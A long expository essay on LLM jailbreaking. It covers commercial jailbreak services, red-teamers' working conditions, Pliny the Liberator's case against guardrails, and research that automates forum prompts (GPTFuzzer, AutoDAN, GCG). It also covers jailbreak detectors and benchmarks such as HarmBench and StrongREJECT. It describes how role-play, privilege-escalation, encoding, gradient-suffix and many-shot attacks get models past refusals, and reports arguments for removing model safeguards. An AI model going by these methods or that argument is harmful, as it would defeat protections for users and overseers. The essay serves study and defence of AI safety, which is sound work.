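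Some jailbreakers sell their work. They have a commercial reason to keep a working method secret, and they may know that their customers are criminals. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Trim, a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that advertises to cybercriminals and, according to security researchers at ThreatDown, resells jailbroken access to xAI's Grok.

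Salaried testers have the best claim to the name "red team", because they work for the company whose model they attack. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, treat testing as labour and ask who does it and on what terms. They work at Microsoft Research, and their essay offers observations from earlier projects, not new data. They point out that employees usually have job security but may be unable to turn down a testing assignment. Non-disclosure agreements may also prevent employees from raising concerns in public. An interviewee who posted every discovery on Twitter faced neither restriction but was not paid for the work.

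Other paid testers have less security. Companies increasingly outsource the work to vendors, often overseas, and Gillespie and colleagues warn that this makes labour protections harder to enforce. For one early project, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Outside experts are in a stronger position, but they may receive prestige, free access to models or the prospect of a job instead of money. OpenAI consulted more than 50 such experts before releasing GPT-4.

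People also move between these groups. Albert went from running Jailbreak Chat to working at Anthropic, and a hobbyist may sell a few hours of testing while publishing everything else for free. The definition describes one way of jailbreaking better than it describes a type of person.

### The psychological cost

Someone who tests a model for the worst things it can produce has to think of them first. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this work "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious person, anticipates a harm, coaxes the model into producing it, documents the result and starts again. To test whether a model will write racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist. Content moderators on social media see equally disturbing material, but they mostly review what others have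 made.

The paper draws on earlier research by Zhang and colleagues, who found poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger and moral injury in red-teamers. Moral injury is the guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Two testers, Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, had written in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that the work "takes a deep emotional toll". They expected to remember one violent image for far too long.

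Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment to explain how someone could feel guilty about a conversation with a machine. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. Their stress was weaker but still measurable when she communicated only through text, which is closer to what a jailbreaker does.

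There is good evidence that some testers suffer serious harm, but it doesn't show how many suffer lasting harm. The paper's most striking figure, that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, comes from a survey of 188 content moderators, not testers. When Anthropic measured the well-being of its own red-teamers, they felt positive about their tasks. Both results could easily be right, since asking a chatbot for insults for an afternoon is not much like spending months on material about child abuse or torture.

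Working conditions can make it worse. A tester who has signed a secrecy agreement may be unable to talk about a bad day, and a contractor may not have health insurance that covers therapy. In its account of its external testing, OpenAI recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Pendse and colleagues also look for protective habits among people in other professions, such as actors who play unpleasant characters and conflict photographers who document terrible scenes.

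Hobbyists can choose their targets and stop whenever they like, which probably gives them some protection. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed talked about pleasure, but one had been testing a counselling chatbot with fairly ordinary personal problems when it suggested suicide. A volunteer in that position has no employer to provide support.

### Pliny and the case for liberation

Some jailbreakers search for limits, work by hand and share everything, but don't want companies to fix what they find because they think the restrictions should be removed. The best known of them calls himself Pliny the Liberator, and previously went by Pliny the Prompter. He is named after the Roman naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius as it erupted and died there.

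On 13 May 2024 he posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI unveiled the model. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him by direct message. He said that he had never jailbroken anything before language models, that he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, and that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. He was earning money from contract work that included some red teaming. Several providers had warned him, but none had banned him.

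VentureBeat dates his Discord server, BASI, to May 2023. That date is hard to reconcile with the interview, in which he said he had started jailbreaking about nine months before it, around August 2023. He also recalled that the server's first members challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs, which OpenAI did not introduce until November 2023. Either the server predates his jailbreaking or VentureBeat's date is wrong.

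The BASI server grew from a handful of Twitter friends to 40,000 members by December 2025, according to the notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview with Pliny and his collaborator John V. (The server appears in the notes as "Bossy", evidently a mishearing.) Many members may only read and not jailbreak anything themselves. Pliny also publishes Libertas, a collection of prompt templates that anyone can copy. BT6, a group of 28 hackers, vets its members for skill and integrity. They only take work if they can publish the resulting data, and Pliny stayed out of a $30,000 Anthropic challenge after demanding the same condition.

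He opposes guardrails partly because he thinks they don't work. In *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Machines, he said that no company had yet built a model he couldn't crack. He argued that extra safeguards make models less capable without keeping out anyone determined, and that people with bad intentions can switch to open models, which anyone can download and strip of restrictions. In his view, ordinary users lose jokes, songs and medical or financial analysis, and they can't see the system prompts, the instructions that shape the answers they get. He concluded that jailbreaks and system prompts should be public, and that the serious work on safety should happen in the physical world.

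Pliny also told VentureBeat that removing a model's "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. So when he says "liberation," he means freeing the AI as well as the user's access to information.

The Latent Space notes summarise Pliny and John V's position by calling guardrails "security theater", meaning measures that look reassuring but protect nobody. Pliny objects to companies restricting the technology at all. Gillespie and colleagues found other critics who use the same phrase but suspect that red teaming and guardrails give companies cover for releasing harmful technology recklessly.

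Guardrails can still be useful if they don't stop Pliny, because most people who might misuse a chatbot lack his unusual skill and persistence. OpenAI's November 2023 update stopped most copied prompts from working, and Anthropic's first classifiers blocked most jailbreaks. Safeguards also matter for people who aren't attacking anything, such as someone who tells a chatbot about their problems and should not be encouraged to die.

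One possible answer is that a single expert can supply everybody else. Pliny roughly does this by publishing his prompts, and he says old ones need only a few retries or changed words to work again. Kriminal's customers don't need any skill either. This weakens the case for guardrails, but it also makes it harder to argue that publishing jailbreaks is harmless. Kriminal also casts some doubt on the claim that misuse simply moves to open models. If open models served criminals equally well, there would be less reason to resell a jailbroken Grok, although convenience may explain part of its appeal.

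In the same interview, Pliny also called content filters "relatively fruitless" but described red teaming as the best chance of finding vulnerabilities and patching them. These views are consistent if the patches belong outside the model, as he and John V argued on Latent Space. This is the most persuasive part of their position, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its email should limit what the agent can do there, however well the model behaves in tests. But the need for protections outside the model doesn't justify removing the ones inside it, and limiting an agent's access doesn't help when the answer itself is dangerous.

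## How researchers turned forum prompts into data and automated attacks

By the spring of 2023, academic researchers were collecting prompts that hobbyists had posted on Reddit and Jailbreak Chat. Some sorted the prompts and tried to explain why they worked. Others fed them to programs that wrote new versions, and later groups monitored the forums for new attacks. Some researchers relied on the hobbyists' work more than others did, and they did not always credit it in proportion to how much they had used it.

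### Sorting and explaining the prompts

For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), Liu, Deng and colleagues collected 78 prompts posted on Jailbreak Chat by 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online prompting guide. They then compared their answers and revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns, which they grouped into three types.

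In "pretending" prompts, the user puts the question in a different setting, such as a role-play or an experiment. In "attention shifting" prompts, the user gives the model another task, such as translating or continuing a text, that also produces the forbidden answer. In "privilege escalation" prompts, the user tells the model that it is in a special mode with fewer restrictions. A prompt could belong to more than one type. About 97% of the prompts used pretending, 18% privilege escalation and 6% attention shifting. The researchers thought pretending was so common because it was easy, whereas a translation trick requires knowing two languages.

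They tried every prompt with 40 questions on eight topics that OpenAI prohibited, five times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost $402.21. The prompts succeeded 87.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% of the time on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives the first figure for GPT-4, but its counts show that it belongs to GPT-3.5.) GPT-4 also answered 29% of the questions without a jailbreak, mainly because it had no working restrictions on two of the topics, political campaigning and government decisions. On the other six, jailbreaks raised the success rate from 5% to 66%.

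The ranking of patterns is much less reliable, because the most and least successful patterns had only two prompts each. Prompts that simulate a jailbreak were the most successful, working 93.5% of the time. Prompts that make the model guess the output of an imaginary program were the least successful, working 69% of the time.

Yi Liu and colleagues also compared four versions of DAN. Version 5.0 worked in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. They concluded that OpenAI had learned to block the older versions, which is plausible. But they tested all the versions in the same period, so the hobbyists may instead have been writing better prompts.

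Wei and colleagues used forum prompts mainly as a baseline for attacks built on their own two explanations of why jailbreaks work, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Four of the 30 methods they tested came from Jailbreak Chat. They chose the two prompts with the most votes on 13 April 2023 and the two with the highest jailbreak scores. The best of the four, a role-play called AIM, got GPT-4 to answer 75% of the 32 harmful requests but got no answers from Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Another, Evil Confidant, failed every time as an ordinary message but worked on 53% of requests when the researchers put it in GPT-4's system prompt.

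The researchers' strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. No single method worked on every request. Their 100% figure counts a request as answered if any one of 28 attacks worked on it.

Claude's resistance to role-play was rather crude. It refused even a harmless question about a mythical creature when it appeared in one of the role-play prompts. Anthropic had probably trained Claude to reject that style of prompt, much as OpenAI's November 2023 update seemed to target known jailbreak texts. Claude was still vulnerable to other styles of attack, as mismatched generalization would predict.

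The same explanation implies that a more capable model can have new weaknesses. When the researchers wrote requests in a common computer encoding, GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand them and gave harmful answers to 3%, while GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter cannot flag text it cannot read. They acknowledged that their evidence for the two explanations was indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details of their training private.

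### Programs that rewrite human prompts

Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and each one may stop working after an update. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the work in *GPTFUZZER* by borrowing from fuzzing, a software testing method dating from 1990 that feeds a program altered inputs until something breaks.

GPTFuzzer began with 77 human-written templates from an earlier research dataset. That dataset was almost certainly Yi Liu's collection of 78, in which case the templates came from Jailbreak Chat. Yu and colleagues wanted to be able to insert any question into a template, and they condensed each template that needed several messages into a single message.

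The program picks a template, favouring those that have worked well but also trying others. It has ChatGPT shorten, extend or rephrase the template, write a new one in a similar style, or merge it with another. It then inserts a harmful question, sends the result to the target model and uses a small classifier to check whether the answer shows that the attack succeeded. If it did, the new template joins the pool and can be used to produce more variants.

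The best human-written template already worked for 99 of 100 questions on ChatGPT, which left little to improve. Meta's Llama 2 was a harder target. The 77 templates together got answers to only 54 questions, and 47 of the templates never worked. GPTFuzzer achieved a success rate of over 90% on Llama 2, even when it started from templates that had failed. Even a forum prompt that failed as a jailbreak could therefore be useful, because it gave the program a structure to improve.

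Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) began *AutoDAN* with a single handwritten prompt from the DAN series, which they trace to walkerspider's Reddit post. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not the Liu who classified the Jailbreak Chat prompts.) Their method is a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. A language model writes many variants of the DAN prompt, and the program scores them and keeps the best. It then swaps sentences between prompts, replaces words with near-synonyms from higher-scoring prompts, and repeats.

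The score is the log-probability that the target model will open its reply in a cooperative way:

score = log P(cooperative opening | prompt and question)

The program needs access to the model's probabilities to calculate this, so the researchers developed their prompts on open models and then tried some of them on GPT-3.5. They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed, which gives an unusually direct measure of the value of the hobbyists' work. In the table below, an attack counts as a success if the reply contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

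| Method | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAN as written by hand | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Basic genetic search from a generic prompt | 27.3% | 30.2% |
| Basic genetic search from DAN | 41.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with a language model rewriting the prompts | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| Full AutoDAN, which also searches word by word | 60.8% | 65.8% |

Starting from DAN instead of the generic prompt raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points on each model and made the search slightly faster. That probably understates the hobbyists' contribution, since the generic prompt told the model to be an assistant that answers every question, which is the basic idea of DAN. But DAN itself hardly worked on these models any more, and most of the final success came from the search. The researchers ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, and they acknowledge that their algorithm did poorly when the model had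 a robust one.

### Attacks that owed the forums little

The cooperative-opening score came from an attack that Andy Zou and colleagues published in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their work grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning system fail. This research is older than ChatGPT. For example, HotFlip, a 2017 paper they cite, describes an attack on programs that classify text.

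Zou's method, called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token would affect the attack's score, then tests promising substitutions, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting string is usually gibberish, unlike the prompts people wrote on r/ChatGPT. An attacker needs access to a model's internals to find the string, but it sometimes works on other models too.

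Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches using AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests released with Zou's attack. Both succeeded about 97% of the time on the open model Vicuna. But GCG's strings are gibberish, which is easy to detect. A filter that rejected improbable text reduced GCG's success rate to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama 2. The same filter had no effect on AutoDAN, whose prompts read like ordinary prose. AutoDAN prompts made for Vicuna also worked 71% of the time on Guanaco, another open model, compared with 12% for GCG's strings. These figures come from Liu's team, which developed AutoDAN, but the weakness they describe in GCG is real, and other researchers had already proposed the filter.

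Another paper named *AutoDAN* (2023), subtitled *Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, describes a program that built prompts from scratch, rather than starting with a human one, and favoured readable text. Some of its prompts used fictional scenes, foreign languages or computer code, and others gave detailed instructions about format. Hobbyists had already been using all of these tricks, but researchers might well have found many of the same weaknesses without them.

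### Monitoring the forums

A detector that recognises current jailbreaks may miss later ones. To measure how quickly this happens, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary chatbot requests, covering February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks were dated forum prompts, which they had checked and relabelled. They simulated the other 3,000 using 76 prompts they had recovered from Jailbreak Chat.

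The researchers drew ten prompts at random for each day. Half the time they imitated a novice, who would tend to pick the prompts with the most votes, and half the time an experienced user, who would prefer the prompts gaining votes fastest. They added a different harmful question to each prompt that lacked one.

Researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels almost eliminated this increase. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one ordinary request in a thousand. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. Retraining on human labels for every new request worked no better than using the detector's own.

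The design of the dataset made this encouraging result more likely. Most of the jailbreaks are repeats of the same 76 texts with new questions attached, so the data was bound to change fairly gradually from week to week. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and would not try to evade it.

Piet and colleagues tested the detector on GCG strings, which it had not seen in training. It caught only 14% of those that produced harmful answers, while a second method caught 79%. The second method separates a suspected jailbreak from its question, tries it with ten other harmful questions, and counts the kinds of harmful answer it produces, so it relies on the jailbreak's effect rather than its wording. It is slower and less accurate on familiar prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts to new kinds of attack.

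Gasmi and colleagues designed PrompTrend to follow the communities more directly. Its programs check for new posts every hour. A keyword filter discards most posts, and a language model assesses the rest. But the published study is a single snapshot from early 2025. The researchers planned to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days but had not yet done so, so they could not show how long a jailbreak lasts or how it spreads.

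PrompTrend also gives each prompt a risk score from 0 to 100, which in this study combined potential harm, sophistication and popularity in the community. Popularity is a sensible addition because an attack's success rate doesn't measure whether anyone uses the prompt. But the scores were only weakly correlated with success (0.318), and none was higher than 47. Prompts scoring 42 to 47 worked less often than those scoring 34 to 41. The researchers then redrew the risk categories so that the success rate rose from each category to the next. They seem to have tested the new categories on the same prompts, so the reported accuracy of 78% is probably too high.

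Jailbreak prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time and those from GitHub 1.3%. Discord's prompts worked better on Claude models than on OpenAI's (3.9% against 1.6%), while GitHub's more technical prompts worked better on OpenAI's (1.8% against 0.9%). The differences are small, but they suggest that a company watching only one community would misjudge its own weaknesses.

### Credit and consent

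Walkerspider received more credit than most prompt writers. Wei and colleagues and Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues cite his Reddit post under his username. Wei and colleagues also credit another Reddit user, Nin_kat, when they discuss splitting up sensitive words, and they cite several people's tweets. Yi Liu and colleagues credit Albert's website for their 78 prompts and a Medium article for DAN, but name none of the people who wrote the prompts. Yu and colleagues credit the dataset they took their templates from. As prompts passed from one collection to the next, credit tended to go to the most recent collector.

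This was partly unavoidable, because hobbyists copied from one another so freely that a prompt could have several authors. A citation may also name the wrong person. To illustrate role-play, Piet and colleagues cite a DAN prompt that another Reddit user posted in 2023, after walkerspider had posted the original.

Researchers seem to have given limiting harm a higher priority than asking permission. Wei and colleagues shared their findings with OpenAI and Anthropic before publication and withheld the exact wording of their strongest attacks. Piet and colleagues justified releasing their dataset partly on the grounds that the techniques were already public. Yi Liu and colleagues offered counselling to participants who might find the material distressing. None of these three papers describes asking the people who wrote the prompts for consent.

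Gasmi and colleagues replaced their sources' identities with codes, which let them keep track of each source without naming it. An ethics board exempted the study from review because it used only public data.

Naming prompt writers gives them recognition, which matters to hobbyists who hope to be hired, but it could also help a company find accounts to ban. Anonymity offers some protection but takes away the recognition and makes it harder to check who discovered what. The protection may also be weaker than it appears, since anyone who has a prompt's exact wording can search for the original post. Asking for consent would respect the writers' wishes, but many would be impossible to reach and the most secretive would probably refuse, which would make the sample less representative.

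The hardest case is the Discord users who had asked one another not to post their prompts on public platforms. A Discord server is also less clearly public than a Reddit forum. Shen and colleagues included Discord prompts in their dataset, which other researchers then reused. Removing usernames would not have helped these users, because they wanted to keep the prompts themselves private.

### Too many jailbreak papers?

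Javier Rando, an AI security researcher, complained in a post titled "Do not write that jailbreak paper" that jailbreak papers had multiplied without teaching readers much. A new attack that beats an older one by a few percentage points mostly confirms that safeguards can fail, which was already clear in 2023.

Researchers have been slower to explain the failures than to produce them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons as still "insufficiently understood" and sets out to refine Wei's two explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests one of those explanations by combining techniques that a model can resist separately. Both papers simplify competing objectives into a conflict between helpfulness and safety, which leaves out the model's tendency to continue text naturally.

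The usual reply is that attacks lead to better defences. Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues make this argument for AutoDAN and add that publishing it does little immediate harm, since hobbyists already post new handwritten jailbreaks on social media every day. The argument about defences has some truth, because Piet's group needed automated attacks to discover how poorly their detector handled anything unfamiliar. AutoDAN's tests also showed how much the human prompt and the search each contributed. Rando's complaint is most convincing when a paper offers only a higher success rate.

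In 2026 researchers began to automate the invention of attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised algorithms that outperformed existing ones. This makes forum prompts less necessary as starting material. People playing with a chatbot on Discord may still stumble on failures that such a system would miss, because it searches only for what its designers chose to score.

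## How jailbreak benchmarks measure success and what they took from the forums

By early 2024 researchers had dozens of attacks, and many papers reported attacks that worked nearly every time. These claims were hard to compare because each team tended to pick its own questions and way of scoring the answers. A benchmark gives every team the same test, made up of a list of forbidden requests, a set of attacks for delivering them, a judge that decides whether each answer counts as a success, and a score that combines the judge's decisions.

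The jailbreak score on Albert's site, Jailbreak Chat, was a rough version of the way academic benchmarks measure success. The benchmarks are larger and much better documented, but it is less clear how much they took from sites like his.

### The attack success rate and its pitfalls

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate for one forbidden behaviour as:

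attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, such as writing a phishing email, and x₁ to x_N are the prompts that an attack produces to elicit it. The model's answer to a prompt is f(xᵢ). The judge, c, returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If 8 of 40 prompts succeed, the success rate is 20%.

The formula doesn't specify how many tries an attacker gets. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time per try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Two researchers could therefore honestly report success rates of 5% and 64% for the same attack on the same model. Real tries are rarely independent, though. If a model always answers 5% of the requests and always refuses the rest, the rate is still 5% after 20 tries. Most models probably fall somewhere in between, so researchers have to run all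 20 tries to learn the rate.

This affected one of the best-known early results. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced the GCG attack, reports a 66% success rate against Google's PaLM 2. The researchers tried up to four gibberish strings on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Because PaLM 2's answers varied, they also checked eight answers to each string, which gave the model up to 32 chances to fail on each request. The best single string worked 36% of the time. Against GPT-4, with one answer per string, the success rate was 47%. The paper explains these methods, but the headline figures look more comparable than they are.

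Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text the model could write also changed the success rate by up to 30%, at least when the judge was a simple search for refusal phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench, published two months later, uses 150 by default.

A test's set-up can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. AutoDAN's developers reported a success rate of 60.8% on Llama 2, but when Mazeika and colleagues ran AutoDAN on three sizes of Llama 2, they got between 0.5% and 2.8%. Mazeika's team used different requests and a judge that checked whether the model had attempted the harmful task, not just whether it had avoided a stock refusal. Other settings may also have differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the judge.

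### Four benchmarks

Before AdvBench, most tests of attacks on language models used narrower tasks, such as fooling a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Zou's team released AdvBench with GCG in July 2023 to test whether an attack could make a chatbot produce harmful text. They wrote 50 harmful instructions and 100 harmful sentences by hand, then repeatedly showed an uncensored model five examples and had it write ten more, until they had about 500 of each. The requests are plain, and AdvBench contains no forum prompts.

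Having a model write the requests was quick but made them repetitive. Of the 520 requests in the released version, 24 are for bomb-making instructions, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in the whole set. An attack that works well on bomb questions is therefore credited with many successes for essentially the same request.

HarmBench, which Zou co-wrote, was published in February 2024, partly in response to this. The team had found that earlier papers used at least nine different test set-ups and compared few of the same attacks. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote 510 behaviours using the summary as a guide. They reserved 410 for final testing and asked researchers not to tune attacks or defences on them.

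A hundred of the behaviours come with background text, such as a profile of a voter for whom the model must write a misleading email. These test uplift better because a search engine is little help with such a specific task. In a small check, one of the researchers found answers on Google for half of a sample of AdvBench requests but for none of the requests with background text.

HarmBench also includes a set of in-the-wild prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, under the name "Human Jailbreaks". Averaged over all the models, these succeeded 27% of the time, compared with about 25% for asking directly. The hobbyists' prompts therefore added little on average, though results differed greatly between models.

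| Model | Direct request | In-the-wild prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 19.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 33.0% | 2.8% |

The prompts doubled the success rate on Vicuna, which has weak safeguards. They lowered it on the November version of GPT-3.5, because the model refused many requests it would have answered without them. This fits Shen and colleagues' evidence that the November update targeted well-known prompts. It also means that a benchmark using such prompts partly measures whether the developer has seen them.

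StrongREJECT appeared in the same month as HarmBench, so it was not a reply to it. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) were more worried about bad questions and generous scoring. Some earlier questions were impossible to answer, such as one asking whether the user had cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Others weren't really forbidden, so the team removed whole categories, including political lobbying, that models almost always answered without a jailbreak. They also dropped questions that any of nine popular models would answer.

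The final set has 313 questions, 221 of them new. The team chose questions that a person with internet access could give a good answer to within an hour, so that judges could check the answers and publishing them would not create a danger. HarmBench's questions with background text were designed to be hard to look up. Both choices have a drawback, because the answers that offer real uplift are the ones that are hard to check.

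StrongREJECT's judge is a language model with a scoring guide. It decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, with both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal makes the first part zero, so it always scores 0. A convincing answer (1) that is only moderately specific (0.5) scores 0.75. The team tested 37 attacks this way, including four from Jailbreak Chat: AIM, Evil Confidant and two prompts about a pretend developer mode.

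Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench* to produce results that other people could reproduce. Many researchers had withheld their prompts, and Jailbreak Chat had gone offline, so the team built a public archive of prompts, answers and verdicts, along with a leaderboard. The benchmark's 100 requests fall into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. The team wrote 55 of the requests and took 18 from AdvBench and the rest from HarmBench and a related competition.

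They also added 100 harmless requests on the same topics, which help identify models that resist jailbreaks simply by refusing almost everything. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%.

AIM, the most popular prompt on Jailbreak Chat, was one of JailbreakBench's four starting attacks. It worked for 90% of requests to Vicuna but for none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. It had worked well on GPT-4 when Wei and colleagues tried it in 2023. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched AIM because it was so popular. That seems right for the GPT models, although Llama 2's score may be due more to its general caution.

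### Documented debts and mere resemblance

The clearest borrowing from the forums was the text of the attacks. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all include prompts that ordinary users wrote or shared, and all three name the collection or website they used. AdvBench is less directly connected to the forums. The paper that introduced it notes that people writing jailbreaks by hand had already tried to make a model open its reply cooperatively, which is what GCG tries to do automatically. The paper also cites academic work for the idea, so the forums were one source among several.

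The forbidden requests mostly came from outside the forums. The 35 questions that StrongREJECT lists under the name "DAN" come from Shen and colleagues' question set, which GPT-4 generated, though the name might suggest that a Reddit user wrote them. The categories of request came from companies' usage policies, according to the HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench papers. This makes the benchmarks relevant to developers, but it also means that a company's rules help decide what counts as a jailbreak. Souly and colleagues warn that these rules can change quickly, and mention that OpenAI had recently lifted a ban on military uses.

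A forum prompt such as AIM is a fixed template with a gap for the question. This is convenient for a benchmark because a program can fill the gap with hundreds of requests in turn. Researchers clearly adopted particular templates from the forums, but they would probably have used fixed texts anyway, because they needed to test every model with the same attack.

Benchmarks may also have taken single-message testing from the forums, where people wanted something they could copy and paste, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence. None of the four papers credits the forums for this choice. Research on fooling text classifiers had used single inputs since before ChatGPT, and testing a single message takes less compute and is easier to score than testing a conversation.

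Some researchers searched answers for apologies and other phrases typical of refusals, and counted any answer without them as a success. Reddit users did something similar when they posted screenshots of ChatGPT saying something forbidden, usually without checking whether it was correct. But the researchers had an obvious reason of their own, since the search cost almost nothing.

### Answers that are no use to anyone

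Searching for refusal phrases was a poor way to judge jailbreaks. JailbreakBench had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts and added 100 harmless examples. The phrase search agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless answers. The best judge, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with special instructions, agreed with them 91% of the time.

Even the better judges' accuracy depends on which answers they are tested on. HarmBench's judge matched human judgments on 93% of the answers in its own team's test but on 78% in JailbreakBench's, where it wrongly flagged many of the harmless examples.

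Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate how much each of 1,361 answers would help someone with a harmful goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than the raters did. It also ranked the attacks badly. For GPT-3.5, its ranking correlated negatively with the human one (−0.39), so the attacks it placed near the top tended to be less useful than those near the bottom. StrongREJECT's judge and HarmBench's were both close to the human ratings.

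Researchers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and had printed the start of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found that GPT-4 had not refused, but its advice to plan the device, gather materials and test the result was too vague to tell anyone how to make a bomb.

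The team suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable. To test this separately from refusals, they applied the 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would answer anyway. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the same attacks applied. In both cases, the attacks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss more precisely. It is hard to grade a bomb recipe, so they trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. They defined the tax as the share of normal accuracy that the model loses:

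jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school mathematics problems right. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by as much as 91%, to roughly 8%. This relative drop is called the jailbreak tax. The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it.

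The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safeguards by rewording math problems to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They compared the results with versions about unicorns and other fantasy subjects to account for the effect of the strange wording. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers more than 99% of the time, but across all the attacks tested, accuracy fell by up to 26%.

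The eight attacks in the study showed no clear link between success rate and tax. The tax was not lower for larger models or higher for harder problems. None of the eight was an unaltered forum prompt, although AutoDAN starts from one, so the study doesn't show how much DAN or AIM would reduce accuracy.

The jailbreak tax offers little reassurance, because some methods barely reduce the quality of a model's answers. One is "many-shot" jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. An attacker who notices that one method gives poor answers can switch to another. The tests also used sums and multiple-choice questions, so the loss could be larger or smaller on a real harmful task.

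HarmBench, however, deliberately counts useless answers as successes, so that its test of safeguards doesn't depend on how capable the model is. If a weak model agrees to write malware but produces code that doesn't work, its refusal training has still failed, and a more capable model with the same training might produce code that does. This measure is sensible for a developer working on refusals, but StrongREJECT is a better guide to how much an attack would help someone today.

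### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses the same prompts against every defence, while an adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack until it works. Chao and colleagues recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks, and explain that reusing old prompts gives only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed. They took this principle from earlier research on attacks against image classifiers, not from the forums.

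HarmBench contains a good example of the problem. Its team trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG by attacking it with constantly updated strings during training. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr, a similar model without this defence.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| In-the-wild prompts | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted GCG and old forum prompts well, but PAIR and TAP, which rewrite their prompts in response to the model's answers, still succeeded about half the time or more. Testing it with only GCG and forum prompts would have overstated its protection.

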